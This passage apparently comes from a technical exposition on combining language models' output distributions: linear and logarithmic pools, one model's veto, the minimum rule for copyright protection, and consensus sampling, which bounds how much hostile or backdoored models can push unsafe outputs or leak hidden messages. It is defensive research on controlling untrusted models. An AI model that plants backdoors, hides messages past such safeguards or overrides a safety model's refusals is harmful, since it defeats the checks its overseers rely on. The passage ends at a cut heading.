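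If a reward function scores all refusals equally, ideal reward tuning leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model. Models tuned from the same reference model on such rewards would therefore have the same distribution over refusal wordings, and the overlap among refusals would be one. The overlap can fall below one when a reward favours a particular wording, or when real training changes the wording by accident, for instance because one model's example refusals all began with the same word. A developer can measure the overlap on a sample of requests that both models refuse.

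### Marginalisation and eventwise independence

The linear pool's behaviour in the table follows from an axiom called marginalisation. Marginalising a distribution means adding up the probabilities within each group of outcomes, so that "Sorry" at 0.90 and "Unfortunately" at 0.01 become "refuse" at 0.91. The axiom requires that grouping and pooling give the same result in either order. Write $p^{\mathcal{G}}$ for the distribution over groups that results from $p$. A pooling rule $F$ satisfies marginalisation if, for every way of grouping the outcomes,

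$$F(p_1,\dots,p_K)^{\mathcal{G}} = F(p_1^{\mathcal{G}},\dots,p_K^{\mathcal{G}})$$

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) illustrates this with an event C that occurs when either of two exclusive events, A and B, occurs. An analyst can calculate each expert's probability for C and pool those probabilities, or pool the probabilities for A and for B separately and add the results. Linear pooling gives the same answer both ways, but logarithmic pooling generally does not.

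In the original running example, whether the logarithmic pool favours refusing or answering depends on whether the tokens are grouped before pooling. Pooling the three tokens separately gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.567. If the developer first groups "Sure" and "However" as openings of an answer, the helpfulness model gives the group 0.95 and the safety model gives it 0.10. Pooling these probabilities with the same weights gives "Sorry" only 0.408, so the pool now favours answering.

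A closely related axiom is eventwise independence. Dietrich and List define it as the requirement that the pooled probability of any event $A$ depend only on the probabilities that the members give to $A$:

$$F(p_1,\dots,p_K)(A) = D_A\big(p_1(A),\dots,p_K(A)\big)$$

Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event $A$ to be a function $D_A$ of only the probabilities that the models assign to $A$. $D_A$ can be any function, and it can differ between events. The logarithmic pool violates this axiom because its normaliser makes each token's pooled probability depend on the models' probabilities for all the other tokens. McConway proved in 1981 that eventwise independence is equivalent to marginalisation.

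Dietrich and List connect the axiom with the democratic idea that individual opinions on an issue should determine the collective opinion on that issue. They also give two practical arguments. The axiom lets a group divide a large problem into separate questions and pool the answers to each, and it prevents anyone from changing the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of events. The second argument applies to decoding too, because a developer fixes the list of outcomes by choosing a vocabulary. If the vocabulary had one token for both refusals, the logarithmic pool would give "Sure" a probability of 0.09. Splitting that token into two would raise the probability to 0.322.

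### The theorem that leads to the linear pool

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that if there are more than two outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity. In Dietrich and List's statement of the theorem, the rule must handle every possible combination of distributions, including those with zero probabilities.

A sketch of the proof uses two groups of outcomes, $A$ and $B$, that do not overlap and leave at least one outcome over. Let $x$ be the list of the members' probabilities for $A$ and $y$ the list for $B$. Since the pooled probabilities must add up,

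$$D_{A\cup B}(x+y) = D_A(x) + D_B(y)$$

If all members share a distribution that gives $B$ probability zero, then by unanimity the pool must too, so $D_B(0) = 0$. Setting $y$ to zero then shows that $D_{A\cup B}$ and $D_A$ are the same function, and setting $x$ to zero shows the same for $D_B$. The same function $D$ therefore applies to every event, and it satisfies $D(x+y) = D(x) + D(y)$. Because its values must stay between zero and one, $D$ must be a weighted sum with non-negative weights, and unanimity makes the weights sum to one.

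The argument fails with only two outcomes, because $A$ and $B$ would then cover both. On a yes-or-no question, every pooling rule satisfies eventwise independence, because a member's probability for "yes" determines its probability for "no".

The theorem rules out a linear pool that gives the safety model more weight on some tokens than on others, which a developer might well want. In the running example, suppose the safety model has a weight of 0.8 for "Sure" and 0.5 for the other two tokens. The weighted averages are 0.188, 0.475 and 0.070, which add up to 0.733. Rescaling them to sum to one gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.648, but this probability then depends on the probabilities the models assign to "Sure", so eventwise independence no longer holds.

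### Objections to marginalisation

Dietrich and List doubt that eventwise independence is reasonable for artificial combinations of events. They see no reason why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on the probability each member gives that combination, when the members also have opinions about snow and about wind. The objection is weaker for refusals, since "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" can both open a refusal and so form a more natural combination than snow and wind.

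*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that marginalisation throws away useful information. In the paper's example, Mr X wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and he consults two professors he does not know. He asks each for four probabilities, one for each combination of Nixon's state and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers may show that he should give one professor a weight of one and the other zero. If he had seen only their probabilities for the two states, equal weights would have been sensible. A rule that uses the same weights in both cases cannot take account of what the fuller answers reveal about a professor's judgement.

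This is a good argument against fixing the weights before looking at the forecasts, but a logarithmic pool with fixed weights cannot identify the unreliable professor either. Any disagreement within a group affects the pool's result, whether or not it is evidence about reliability. In the two-refusals example, the extra detail concerns only wording, yet in the pool it affects how often the system complies.

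Another objection to the linear pool is that it can lose the models' agreement that two features are independent. Suppose four opening phrases are a formal refusal, an informal refusal, a formal acceptance and an informal acceptance, and both models treat style and decision as independent. One model refuses with probability 0.9 and is formal with probability 0.9, while for the other both probabilities are 0.1. The linear pool gives refusal and formality probability 0.5 each, but it gives a formal refusal 0.41 instead of the 0.25 that independence requires. A user would therefore see formality and refusal go together, although they are independent in each model. The logarithmic pool gives a formal refusal 0.25, because a geometric mean of products is itself a product.

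Even so, logarithmic pools do not preserve every independence. Koliander and colleagues distinguish between preserving the factorisation of a whole distribution, which weighted products do, and preserving the independence of any two events. Dietrich and List note that linear, geometric and multiplicative pools all fail the stronger requirement unless one member alone determines the result. They also question whether the requirement is worth having when the independence is accidental rather than causal.

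### The conflict with external Bayesianity

Marginalisation supports the linear pool, and external Bayesianity supports the logarithmic pool. Genest showed in 1984 that imposing both axioms produces a consensus that ignores all but one of the opinions. The full set of conditions, stated in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), is marginalisation, external Bayesianity and unanimity. Only a dictatorship, which always returns the distribution of one particular member, can satisfy all three.

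By the theorem for linear pools, marginalisation and unanimity leave only linear pools with fixed weights when there are more than two outcomes. A linear pool commutes with a common update only if its weights change with the members' normalisers. If two or more members have non-zero weight, some distributions give them different normalisers, so a pool with fixed weights does not always commute with the update. The exception is a pool with all its weight on one member.

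Unanimity excludes a trivial rule that always gives one chosen token a probability of one, regardless of the models' predictions. This rule would satisfy both of the other axioms.

The conflict disappears when a question has only two outcomes, because the logarithmic pool then satisfies all four conditions. A developer could therefore compute each model's total probability of refusing, pool these probabilities logarithmically, and then take the wording from whichever model they prefer. For the two models that refuse in different words, this would give a refusal rate of 0.91. The developer would have to decide in advance which openings count as refusals, which is not always clear, as with "However".

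Some statisticians deny that the conflict matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that Lindley, and also Genest and Zidek, objected that a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief and need not behave like one. This objection has some force for a decoder, which uses the pooled distribution only to pick tokens. But if the decoder answers a dangerous request that both models would usually have refused, the user has reason to complain whether or not a pool should behave like an individual.

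Faria and Smith describe two attempts to escape impossibility results of this kind. One weakens the assumptions about how the group behaves, and has had little success. The other, which they follow, no longer requires a rule to work for every problem. Koliander and colleagues warn that a rule can satisfy many axioms without being useful, since dictatorship satisfies ten of those they consider.

### When the models have separate evidence

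Dietrich and List argue that the unanimity axiom is right only when the experts share their information. Their argument for multiplying independent evidence counts against unanimity, for low probabilities as well as high ones. If each expert's own evidence has lowered the probability of an event to 0.1, the group's probability should be below 0.1.

They also question a much weaker axiom, indifference preservation, which applies only when every member's distribution is flat. A flat distribution can still contain information if the member started from one that was not flat. Suppose a reference model gives "Sure" 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.10, and two tuned models each give both tokens 0.50. Each round of training has divided the odds of "Sure" by nine. If the two rounds drew on separate evidence, the combined model should divide the reference odds by nine twice, which gives odds of 1 to 9, or a probability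 of 0.10 for "Sure".

Preserving unanimity can be correct even when the members have private evidence. In Baccelli and Stewart's setting, the members share a prior and their evidence only rules out outcomes. If their final distributions are identical, they must have ruled out the same outcomes, so combining their evidence adds nothing and the shared distribution is correct.

This argument against unanimity does not justify the logarithmic pool's treatment of the two refusals. Suppose the reference model gives "Sure" 0.50, and separate evidence led each tuned model to lower it to 0.09. The combined probability should be about 0.01, but the logarithmic pool raises it to 0.322. The corrected product, which divides out the extra copy of the reference model, is also wrong when applied to single tokens. If the reference model gives the two refusals 0.25 each, the corrected product gives "Sure"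 0.184, compared with 0.01 when the refusals are grouped first.

### Why token-level and response-level pooling differ

A next-token distribution groups responses by their next token. For example, the probability that a response begins with "Sure" is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin with "Sure". Token-level pooling combines the models' distributions after this grouping, while response-level pooling combines their distributions over whole responses before any grouping. Because the logarithmic pool violates marginalisation, the two methods can give different probabilities even for the first token.

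The formula for groups applies directly. Let $\pi_i(c \mid a)$ be the probability that model $i$ continues with the text $c$ after the first token $a$. In the response-level pool, the probability of opening with $a$ is

$$p_{\text{resp}}(a) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(a)^{w_i}\times A(a), \qquad A(a) = \sum_c\prod_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i(c \mid a)^{w_i}$$

Token-level pooling leaves out the overlap $A(a)$. Kurennoy and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted models that both assign 3/8 to one first token and 5/8 to another. After the first token, the models agree on what follows. After the second, one model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses them, so the overlap is $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}$, or 0.6. The response-level pool multiplies 3/8 by 1 and 5/8 by 0.6. Both products are 3/8, so each first token gets probability one half. The token-level pool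 keeps 5/8 for the second token, so by the response-level standard it too often chooses a path on which the models soon disagree.

Unlike the token-level pool, the response-level pool adds up rewards correctly, but it also extends the two-refusals problem to the whole text. Suppose both models give probability 0.91 to "I", which opens a refusal, and 0.09 to "Sure". After "I", one model nearly always writes "cannot" and the other "must", as in "must decline", with the same split as before. After "Sure", the models agree on everything. The token-level pool gives "Sure" 0.09, since the models agree on the first token. The response-level pool gives it 0.322, because the disagreement about the second word lowers the combined weight of the refusals. Over a long text, the outcome depends on whether the models' refusals overlap more or less than their compliant answers do.

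The linear pool satisfies marginalisation, so it gives the same first-token distribution whether it combines the models token by token or over whole responses. The two methods differ only from the second token on, when the response-level pool shifts weight towards the models that gave the text so far a higher probability.

Writing one token at a time involves two operations on a distribution over responses. One adds up the continuations of each possible next token, and the other discards every response that does not begin with the text so far. A rule that commuted with both would give the same results whether it combined the models' distributions over whole responses or over each next token. The linear pool commutes with adding up, and the logarithmic pool commutes with discarding. Discarding is an update by factors of zero and one, so the reasoning behind Genest's conflict applies, and among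 rules that satisfy unanimity, only a dictatorship commutes with both operations.

### The prompt-intersection experiment

Chan and colleagues tested how much the level matters in a small experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They gave the model two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two distributions should favour people who are both physicists and authors. Using the same model for both prompts removes differences in training or vocabulary.

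Chan and colleagues produced 200 completions with a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial texts at each step. The search ranked texts by the token-level product, rescaled at every step. Chan and colleagues then scored each finished completion in two ways. The token-level score was the completion's probability under that step-by-step product. The response-level score was the product of the whole completion's probabilities under the two prompts, rescaled over the 200 completions.

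The independent standard was the probability of each completion after a third prompt that states the intersection outright, "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with this standard was 0.958 for the response-level scores and 0.090 for the token-level scores, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.24).

The token-level product gave relatively too much probability to vague completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", a scientist who also wrote popular books. Chan and colleagues attribute this to openings such as "a" and "my", which are fairly probable under both prompts, so the token-level product favours them before it can account for how the completion ends. As in the example from Kurennoy and colleagues, the distributions agree on the next token but disagree about what comes after it.

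Chan and colleagues call the experiment an illustration, and it covers only one pair of prompts. The search selected completions by their token-level scores, so the correlations cover only texts that token-level pooling had already rated highly. Part of the 0.958 correlation may also come from completions that are common under all three prompts, whether or not they name someone in both professions. Even so, the gap between the two correlations is too large to treat the token-level product as a harmless shortcut in this case.

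### Sampling from the response-level pool

The response-level pool takes too much computation to evaluate exactly, so Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a way to approximate it with an ordinary token-level decoder. For each response, the decoder records the normalisers at all tokens and multiplies them together. The response-level probability is proportional to the token-level probability times this product, so the token-level decoder overproduces the responses on which the models disagreed most.

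The method, independence Metropolis–Hastings, generates several responses and goes through them in order. It replaces the current response with the next one if the new one has a larger product of normalisers, and otherwise does so with probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the current one. In the two-token example, one step moves the probability of the second option from 0.625 to 0.531, towards the target of 0.5. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for any number of responses, this method gets at least as close to the target as the common alternative of drawing one response with probability proportional to its product. In problems small enough to compute exactly, the first step removed about 70 to 95% of the average initial divergence from the target.

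Length limits both methods, because neither can return a response that the token-level decoder never generated. For responses built by repeating the two-token example, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with length. Chan and colleagues instead use sequential Monte Carlo to correct partial texts as they grow. This method extends many candidates in parallel and periodically replaces low-weight candidates with copies of higher-weight ones.

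### Whether pooling can benefit every model

A more ambitious kind of unanimity asks whether every model can be better off in the pool than alone. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* treats each model as an agent whose welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. The paper justifies this by pointing out that standard training maximises log-probability, and it borrows from a theory in neuroscience the idea that an agent favours the outcomes it predicts. A member's welfare gap is its expected welfare when the pool chooses the outcome, minus its expected welfare when it chooses alone:

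$$\Delta_i = \sum_t p_{\text{pool}}(t)\log p_i(t) - \sum_t p_i(t)\log p_i(t)$$

The paper calls a group unanimously compositional if no member has a negative gap.

Under a linear pool, this can happen only if nobody gains. A short calculation shows that the weighted average of the gaps is

$$\sum_i w_i\Delta_i = -\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\, D(p_j\,\|\,p_i)$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever two members with positive weight differ, so at least one member must lose. The paper's intuition is that a linear pool picks a member at random, and that member may have very different preferences.

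The logarithmic pool has the same limitation when there are only two outcomes. If two members differ, the pool's probability for each outcome lies strictly between theirs. A member gains only if the pool is more confident than that member in the outcome it already favours, so the two members cannot both gain.

With three or more outcomes, every model in the pool can gain. Suppose two models both give "Sorry" 0.90, but the first gives the two remaining tokens 0.07 and 0.03, while the second gives them 0.03 and 0.07. The equally weighted logarithmic pool gives "Sorry" 0.908 and the other two tokens 0.046 each. Each model's expected log score rises slightly, from −0.386 to −0.381, because the pool puts more probability on the token that both models rate most likely. The paper proves that there are groups of any size in which every member gains.

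Other groups, such as the helpfulness and safety models in the running example, have no suitable weights. The helpfulness model gives "Sorry" and "However" a probability of 0.05 each, so it gains only if the pool gives "Sure" more than 0.90. Any positive weight on the safety model lowers the odds of "Sure" against both other tokens, so the pool always gives "Sure" less than 0.90. With equal weights, the welfare gaps are −1.87 for the helpfulness model and −1.30 for the safety model.

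The measure of welfare is open to question because it favours concentrated distributions. In the example where both models' welfare rises, a decoder that always produced "Sorry" would give each model an expected log score of −0.105, far better than the pool does. A model's welfare can rise even when a decoder only sharpens that model's own distribution by lowering the temperature. For models tuned on rewards, the log-probability of a response combines its reward with its log-probability under the reference model, so a member's welfare can rise because the pool produces more predictable text, while its training reward falls.

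## Veto: how far one model can suppress a token

The equally weighted logarithmic pool of the helpfulness and safety models gives "Sure" a probability of 0.254, although the safety model gives it only 0.01. If the safety model gave it exactly zero, the pool would too, however high its probability under the helpfulness model. Any member of the pool can therefore veto an outcome by giving it probability zero.

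### Exact zeros and truncation

The veto follows from multiplication, because zero raised to any positive power is zero and a single zero factor makes the whole product zero. A model with a weight of 0.01 therefore has the same veto as a model with a weight of 0.99. In a linear pool, by contrast, "Sure" would keep half of the helpfulness model's 0.90. Chan and colleagues place both rules in the family of generalised means, indexed by a number τ. The minimum lies at minus infinity, the geometric mean at zero, the arithmetic mean at one and the maximum at plus infinity. Only rules with τ at or below zero have the veto.

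A softmax never returns an exact zero, so the veto in an ordinary decoder is a matter of degree. The safety model can make "Sure" very improbable, but the helpfulness model can still raise its combined probability.

Truncation restores the exact veto. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps a model's $k$ most probable tokens and sets the rest to zero. If the safety model keeps only its two most probable tokens, it drops "Sure", and the pool gives that token zero probability. If it keeps three, "Sure" returns with a probability of 0.254. Top-k truncation depends only on a token's rank, so it can remove a harmless synonym just below the cut-off and keep a dangerous word just above it.

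If the models truncate separately and keep no token in common, the pool is undefined, as with separate masks. The decoder then has to relax the cut-off, fall back on one model or stop.

*Defense via Consensus* (2026) combines truncated lists of token probabilities from several teacher models to keep a student model from picking up their hidden traits. One of its rules takes the smaller of two models' probabilities, so it excludes any token missing from either list and abstains when the lists share no tokens. A second rule adds a base model and, when there are two other models, amounts to taking the median of the three probabilities for each token. A token then remains a candidate if at least two of the three lists contain it, so this rule answers whenever the minimum rule does. In the paper's tests, the minimum rule abstained far more often than the median rule on prompts that probed for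 the hidden trait.

### How low the safety model has to go

Without exact zeros, a developer can still ask how improbable the safety model must make "Sure" to hold it down in the pool. Let $O$ be the helpfulness model's odds of "Sure" to "Sorry", $q$ the safety model's odds and $w$ the safety model's weight. The pooled odds are $O^{1-w}q^{w}$. To keep them at or below a target $\varepsilon$, the safety model needs

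$$q \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{O^{1-w}}\right)^{1/w}$$

In the running example, $O$ is 18 and the safety model's odds are 1 to 90, or about 0.011. The table shows what a pooled-odds target of 0.01 would require. At those odds, the probability of "Sure" is just below 1%.

| Rule | Highest odds the safety model may give | Factor by which its present odds must fall |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, $w = 0.2$ | about 1 in $10^{15}$ | 12 trillion |
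| Logarithmic pool, $w = 0.5$ | 5.6 in a million | 2,000 |
| Logarithmic pool, $w = 0.8$ | 1.5 in a thousand | 7.2 |
| Product of experts | 5.6 in ten thousand | 20 |

For the product, both exponents are one, so the condition is $q \le \varepsilon/O$. Although the safety model's exponent is larger than in the pool with $w = 0.8$, the helpfulness model's is too, so the product requires a lower $q$ than that pool does.

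Because of the exponent $1/w$, a model with a small weight must assign a token much lower odds to suppress it. With two equally weighted models, a target ten times stricter requires the suppressing model's odds to be 100 times lower. At a weight of 0.2, they must be 100,000 times lower. A safety model has this weight when it is one of five equally weighted models, so each model added for another purpose weakens its graded veto, although assigning a token zero probability would still exclude it.

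The highest permitted odds also depend on the helpfulness model's confidence. If that model's odds rose from 18 to 180, the limit would fall tenfold at equal weights, but only to a little over half its former value at a weight of 0.8.

These odds can be converted into a reward difference. In the running example, the reference model's odds of "Sure" to "Sorry" are 2 to 1, and ideal tuning divides them by $e$ raised to the reward difference over β. If we treat each opening as a whole response, the present safety model corresponds to a difference of 5.2β in favour of refusing. Meeting the target would take about 12.8β at equal weights and 7.2β at a weight of 0.8. A developer who wants a strong veto can therefore raise the safety model's weight, or train it with a larger reward difference or a lower β.

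The target also applies to only one choice of token. If a response could turn harmful at 50 separate points, each with pooled odds of 0.01, the chance that it does so at least once would be about 39%. A model that suppresses a dangerous opening must therefore suppress dangerous continuations too.

### A bound for a set of forbidden tokens

Developers usually want to suppress many tokens or responses at once. Let $U$ be the forbidden set and $p_i(U)$ the total probability that model $i$ gives it. Before rescaling, the logarithmic pool gives $U$ the weighted geometric mean of these totals multiplied by the models' overlap within $U$. With non-negative weights the overlap is never more than one, so

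$$p_{\text{log}}(U) \le \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(U)^{w_i}$$

The bound is zero if any model with a positive weight gives the whole set $U$ zero probability. Otherwise, the bound also depends on the other models' probabilities. Suppose the safety model gives $U$ a probability of one in a million, the helpfulness model gives it one half, and the weights are equal. The geometric mean is 0.0007. Even if the models agree completely on how to choose among the permitted tokens, $Z$ is about 0.71, so the bound is 0.001, a thousand times the probability the safety model gives $U$.

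When the models disagree about the permitted tokens, $Z$ falls and the bound loosens further. The same effect raised the probability of "Sure" for the two models that refuse in different words. If the overlap among the permitted tokens here were only 0.1, $Z$ would fall to about 0.07 and the bound would rise to about 0.01.

For whole responses, $Z$ can become very small. If the models' overlap is 0.95 at every token, regardless of the preceding text, their overlap over 100 tokens is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Dividing by this $Z$ multiplies the geometric mean by about 170. A bound that looks strict for one token may therefore be useless for a long answer, unless the models assign even smaller probabilities to forbidden responses.

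### The veto works in both directions

The formula applies equally to dangerous tokens and refusals, so a model can suppress "Sorry" in the same way that a safety model suppresses "Sure".

Suppose two cautious models each give "Sorry" a probability of 0.99 and "Sure" 0.01, while a third gives "Sorry" one in a billion and "Sure" nearly 1. The table shows the results for each rule, with equal weights if the rule uses them.

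| Rule | "Sorry" | "Sure" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Minimum, rescaled | nearly 0 | nearly 1 | 0 |
| Minimum, not rescaled | nearly 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the logarithmic pool, the two cautious models each contribute odds of 1 to 99 for "Sure" over "Sorry", and the third contributes odds of a billion to one. The pooled odds are the cube root of $10^9/99^2$, or about 47 to 1. The third model would have outweighed the other two with any odds above $99^2$, or 9,801 to 1, which a model reaches by giving "Sorry" a probability of about 0.0001.

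Tampering with a model could produce such figures, but so could ordinary training. If helpfulness training penalises needless refusals so heavily that "Sorry" scores 20β below "Sure", ideal tuning divides the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by about 485 million. A linear pool limits this effect, because no model can change a probability by more than its weight in the pool.

A developer could limit how far one model can suppress a token by setting a floor under its probabilities. A floor of 0.001 would raise the third model's probability for "Sorry" to 0.001, and the logarithmic pool's probability for "Sure" would be 0.32 instead of 0.98. But the same floor on a safety model would prevent the pool from reaching the odds of 5.6 in a million. Setting a floor only for the helpfulness model would avoid that, provided the developer knows in advance which model's low probabilities to trust.

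The rescaled minimum gives the most extreme result here, though it may look like the most cautious rule. The smallest probability for "Sure" is 0.01, from the cautious models, and the smallest for "Sorry" is one in a billion, from the third model. These add up to barely more than 0.01, so dividing by their sum raises "Sure" from 0.01 to nearly one. The third model has all but eliminated "Sorry", and rescaling gives the missing probability to "Sure", even though the cautious models' own probabilities have not changed.

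If the decoder does not rescale, it can treat the missing 0.99 as the probability of abstaining (giving no answer), so "Sure" stays at 0.01. Abstaining helps less with an unscaled geometric mean, which gives "Sure" 0.046, because a geometric mean is higher than the smallest probability whenever the models differ.

### The minimum rule and copyright

The minimum has a stronger bound than the logarithmic pool. Each token's smallest probability is no higher than any particular model's probability for it, so adding over a forbidden set gives

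$$p_{\text{min}}(U) \le \frac{1}{Z_{\text{min}}}\min_i p_i(U), \qquad Z_{\text{min}} = \sum_t \min_i p_i(t)$$

The bound depends only on the model that gives $U$ the lowest probability. Chan and colleagues similarly interpret the rescaled minimum as the distribution whose largest ratio to any member's probability is as small as possible.

In the running example, the smallest probabilities are 0.01 for "Sure" and 0.05 for each of "Sorry" and "However". They sum to 0.11, so rescaling gives 0.091, 0.455 and 0.455. "Sure" falls from 0.254 in the logarithmic pool to 0.091. But the rule gives "Sorry" and "However" the same probability, although the safety model considers "Sorry" ten times as probable as "However". The minimum also has no weights, so a user cannot adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety.

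Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used this rule to prevent a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. They call a model near access-free if its output distribution stays close to that of a safe model, which never had access to the work. Under their strictest measure of closeness, a limit of $k$ bits means that no output is more than $2^k$ times as probable as it is under the safe model. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), also on copyright, notes that the construction treats the training algorithm as a black box and so works with any algorithm.

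In the simplest version, each copyrighted work appears only once in the data. The developer splits the data in two and trains one model on each half. For any given work, at least one model has never seen it and can serve as the safe model. The developer need not know which one, because the minimum bounds the output by both. For two models, $Z_{\text{min}}$ equals one minus their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The guarantee is therefore

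$$p_{\text{min}}(U) \le \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(U)}{1 - \text{TV}(p_1, p_2)}$$

where $U$ is the set of outputs that resemble the work too closely. In one of their examples, each model recites its own memorised text half the time and otherwise follows a distribution that both have learned. The probability of each text is zero under the other model, so the minimum discards both texts and returns the shared distribution.

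The equally weighted logarithmic pool gives the same result in that example, and Vyas and colleagues offer it as an alternative. But their guarantee limits only the average logarithm of the ratio between the pool's probability and the safe model's, so a rare output can still exceed the limit. They must also assume that the ratio seldom strays far from its average, and even then a small probability of exceeding the limit remains.

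They tested both rules token by token on pairs of small language models, each trained on a separate part of a web-text collection. For the minimum rule, the average bound was 7% of the next token's entropy (a measure of how unpredictable it is) with 350-million-parameter models and 13% with 125-million-parameter models. If these averages held at every token, the probability of reproducing a text would fall exponentially with its length, because each token would lower the text's probability under the safe model by a much larger factor than the bound lets the combined model raise it. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind this calculation do not strictly hold.

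As with the logarithmic pool, combining the models token by token generally gives a different result from combining whole responses. Vyas and colleagues use rejection sampling to sample from the minimum over whole responses. In the version closest to the minimum, the program draws a complete response $y$ from the first model, accepts it with probability $\min\{1, p_2(y)/p_1(y)\}$, and tries again if it rejects it. Multiplying $p_1(y)$ by the acceptance probability gives the smaller of the two probabilities, so the accepted responses follow the rescaled minimum exactly. If no response has positive probability under both models, the program never accepts anything, and no distribution can satisfy the guarantee for any finite number of bits.

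### How consensus sampling works

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir's *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) builds on this method but adds the option of giving up. Some of the $K$ models may be actively hostile. The developer chooses how many models to rely on, $s$, without having to say which ones, and a maximum number of attempts, $m$. For each prompt, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. It picks one of the $K$ models at random and draws a complete response from it.
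2. It computes the probability that every model gives to that response and sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest.
3. It accepts the response with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all $K$.
4. If it rejects the response, it starts again. After $m$ rejections it abstains.

A response will almost certainly pass if all the models assign it about the same probability, but it will almost certainly fail if one model assigns it a relatively high probability and the others assign it almost none, even if the first model generated it.

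Write $p_{(1)}(y), \dots, p_{(K)}(y)$ for the sorted probabilities. The chance of drawing $y$ in one attempt is the average of all $K$, which cancels against the denominator of the acceptance probability. One attempt therefore returns $y$ with probability

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} p_{(j)}(y)$$

Let $Z_s$ be the sum of $g(y)$ over all responses. The algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z_s)^m$, and when it answers, it returns $y$ with probability $g(y)/Z_s$. With $s = 1$ and no limit on attempts, this distribution is the rescaled minimum. With $s = K$, the algorithm accepts every response, and the distribution is the equally weighted linear pool over whole responses.

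The three-model example shows how much the choice of $s$ matters. The results below assume that "Sorry" and "Sure" stand for complete responses and that the algorithm makes up to ten attempts.

| Models relied on | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 1$ | nearly 0 | 0.096 | 0.904 |
| $s = 2$ | 0.979 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| $s = 3$ | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 |

With $s = 1$, the third model can no longer force the system to comply, but it can usually stop the system from answering. With $s = 2$, it can do neither. The two lowest probabilities for "Sorry" are one in a billion and 0.99, so their arithmetic mean is still 0.495, whereas their geometric mean would be close to zero.

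Kalai and colleagues introduce the idea with an even simpler rule, which takes the median of the models' probabilities and rescales it. In this example the median gives "Sure" 0.01, because two of the three models assign it that probability. They do not adopt this rule, because they know of no efficient way to sample from the median over whole responses and because its safety depends on an overlap that nobody can calculate without knowing which models are safe.

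### What consensus sampling guarantees

For any set $U$ of unsafe responses, the probability that the algorithm returns one of them is at most

$$m \times \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} p_{(j)}(U)$$

where $p_{(j)}(U)$ is the $j$th lowest of the models' total probabilities for $U$. In words, the risk is no more than $m$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The proof takes two steps. In each attempt, the $s$ lowest probabilities for a response average no more than the probabilities that the $s$ safest models give it, so the chance of returning something in $U$ is at most those models' average risk. With $m$ attempts, the total chance is at most $m$ times as large.

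The bound holds for every set of responses $U$, so nobody has to define $U$ in advance or be able to recognise its members. Kalai and colleagues have in mind computer code with a hidden vulnerability, or an image with a secret message, and they cite proofs that such things can be impossible to detect from the output alone. A well-behaved model is extremely unlikely to produce a particular hidden message, and a hostile model cannot make the others assign it a higher probability.

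The same reasoning limits how much information a hostile model can pass on. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm behaves as if it drew $m$ responses from the safe models alone and let the other models influence only which of these to return, or whether to return none. With $m+1$ possible outcomes, a single response can carry at most $\log_2(m+1)$ bits of information from the other models, or about 3.5 bits when $m = 10$. Repeated use can leak more.

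For two models and $s = 1$, the running example shows the drawback of allowing more attempts. The table again treats the three openings as complete responses.

| Attempts | Abstention | Probability of "Sure" | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.890 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.558 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.312 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.091 | 0.50 |

As the probability of abstaining falls to 0, the probability of "Sure" approaches 0.091, its value under the rescaled minimum. Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that abstains less often than this one must have a worse guarantee against the least favourable choice of $s$ safe models.

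The multiplier $m$ makes the method unsuitable for common failures. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) gave the example of models that an attacker can trick into a harmful answer perhaps 5% of the time. With a multiplier of 10, the guarantee allows harmful answers up to 50% of the time. The guarantee is useful when an aligned model's risk is so small that multiplying it by ten hardly matters. According to the paper, some prompts also defeat the safeguards of many models at once, in which case there may be no safe majority to rely on. The method is better suited to backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than $K-s$ models.

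Consensus sampling explicitly builds on the work of Vyas and colleagues. Their minimum rule is analogous to its $s = 1$ case, and its guarantee has the same form as near access-freeness. Their copyright method, however, relies on the developer's own division of the data, which gives no reason to expect adversarial models. Consensus sampling instead assumes that enough of the models are safe and allows the rest to have any probability distribution. It still requires each model's reported probabilities to match the distribution it samples from, so the analysis does not cover an adversary who can misreport them.

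### The cost of abstaining

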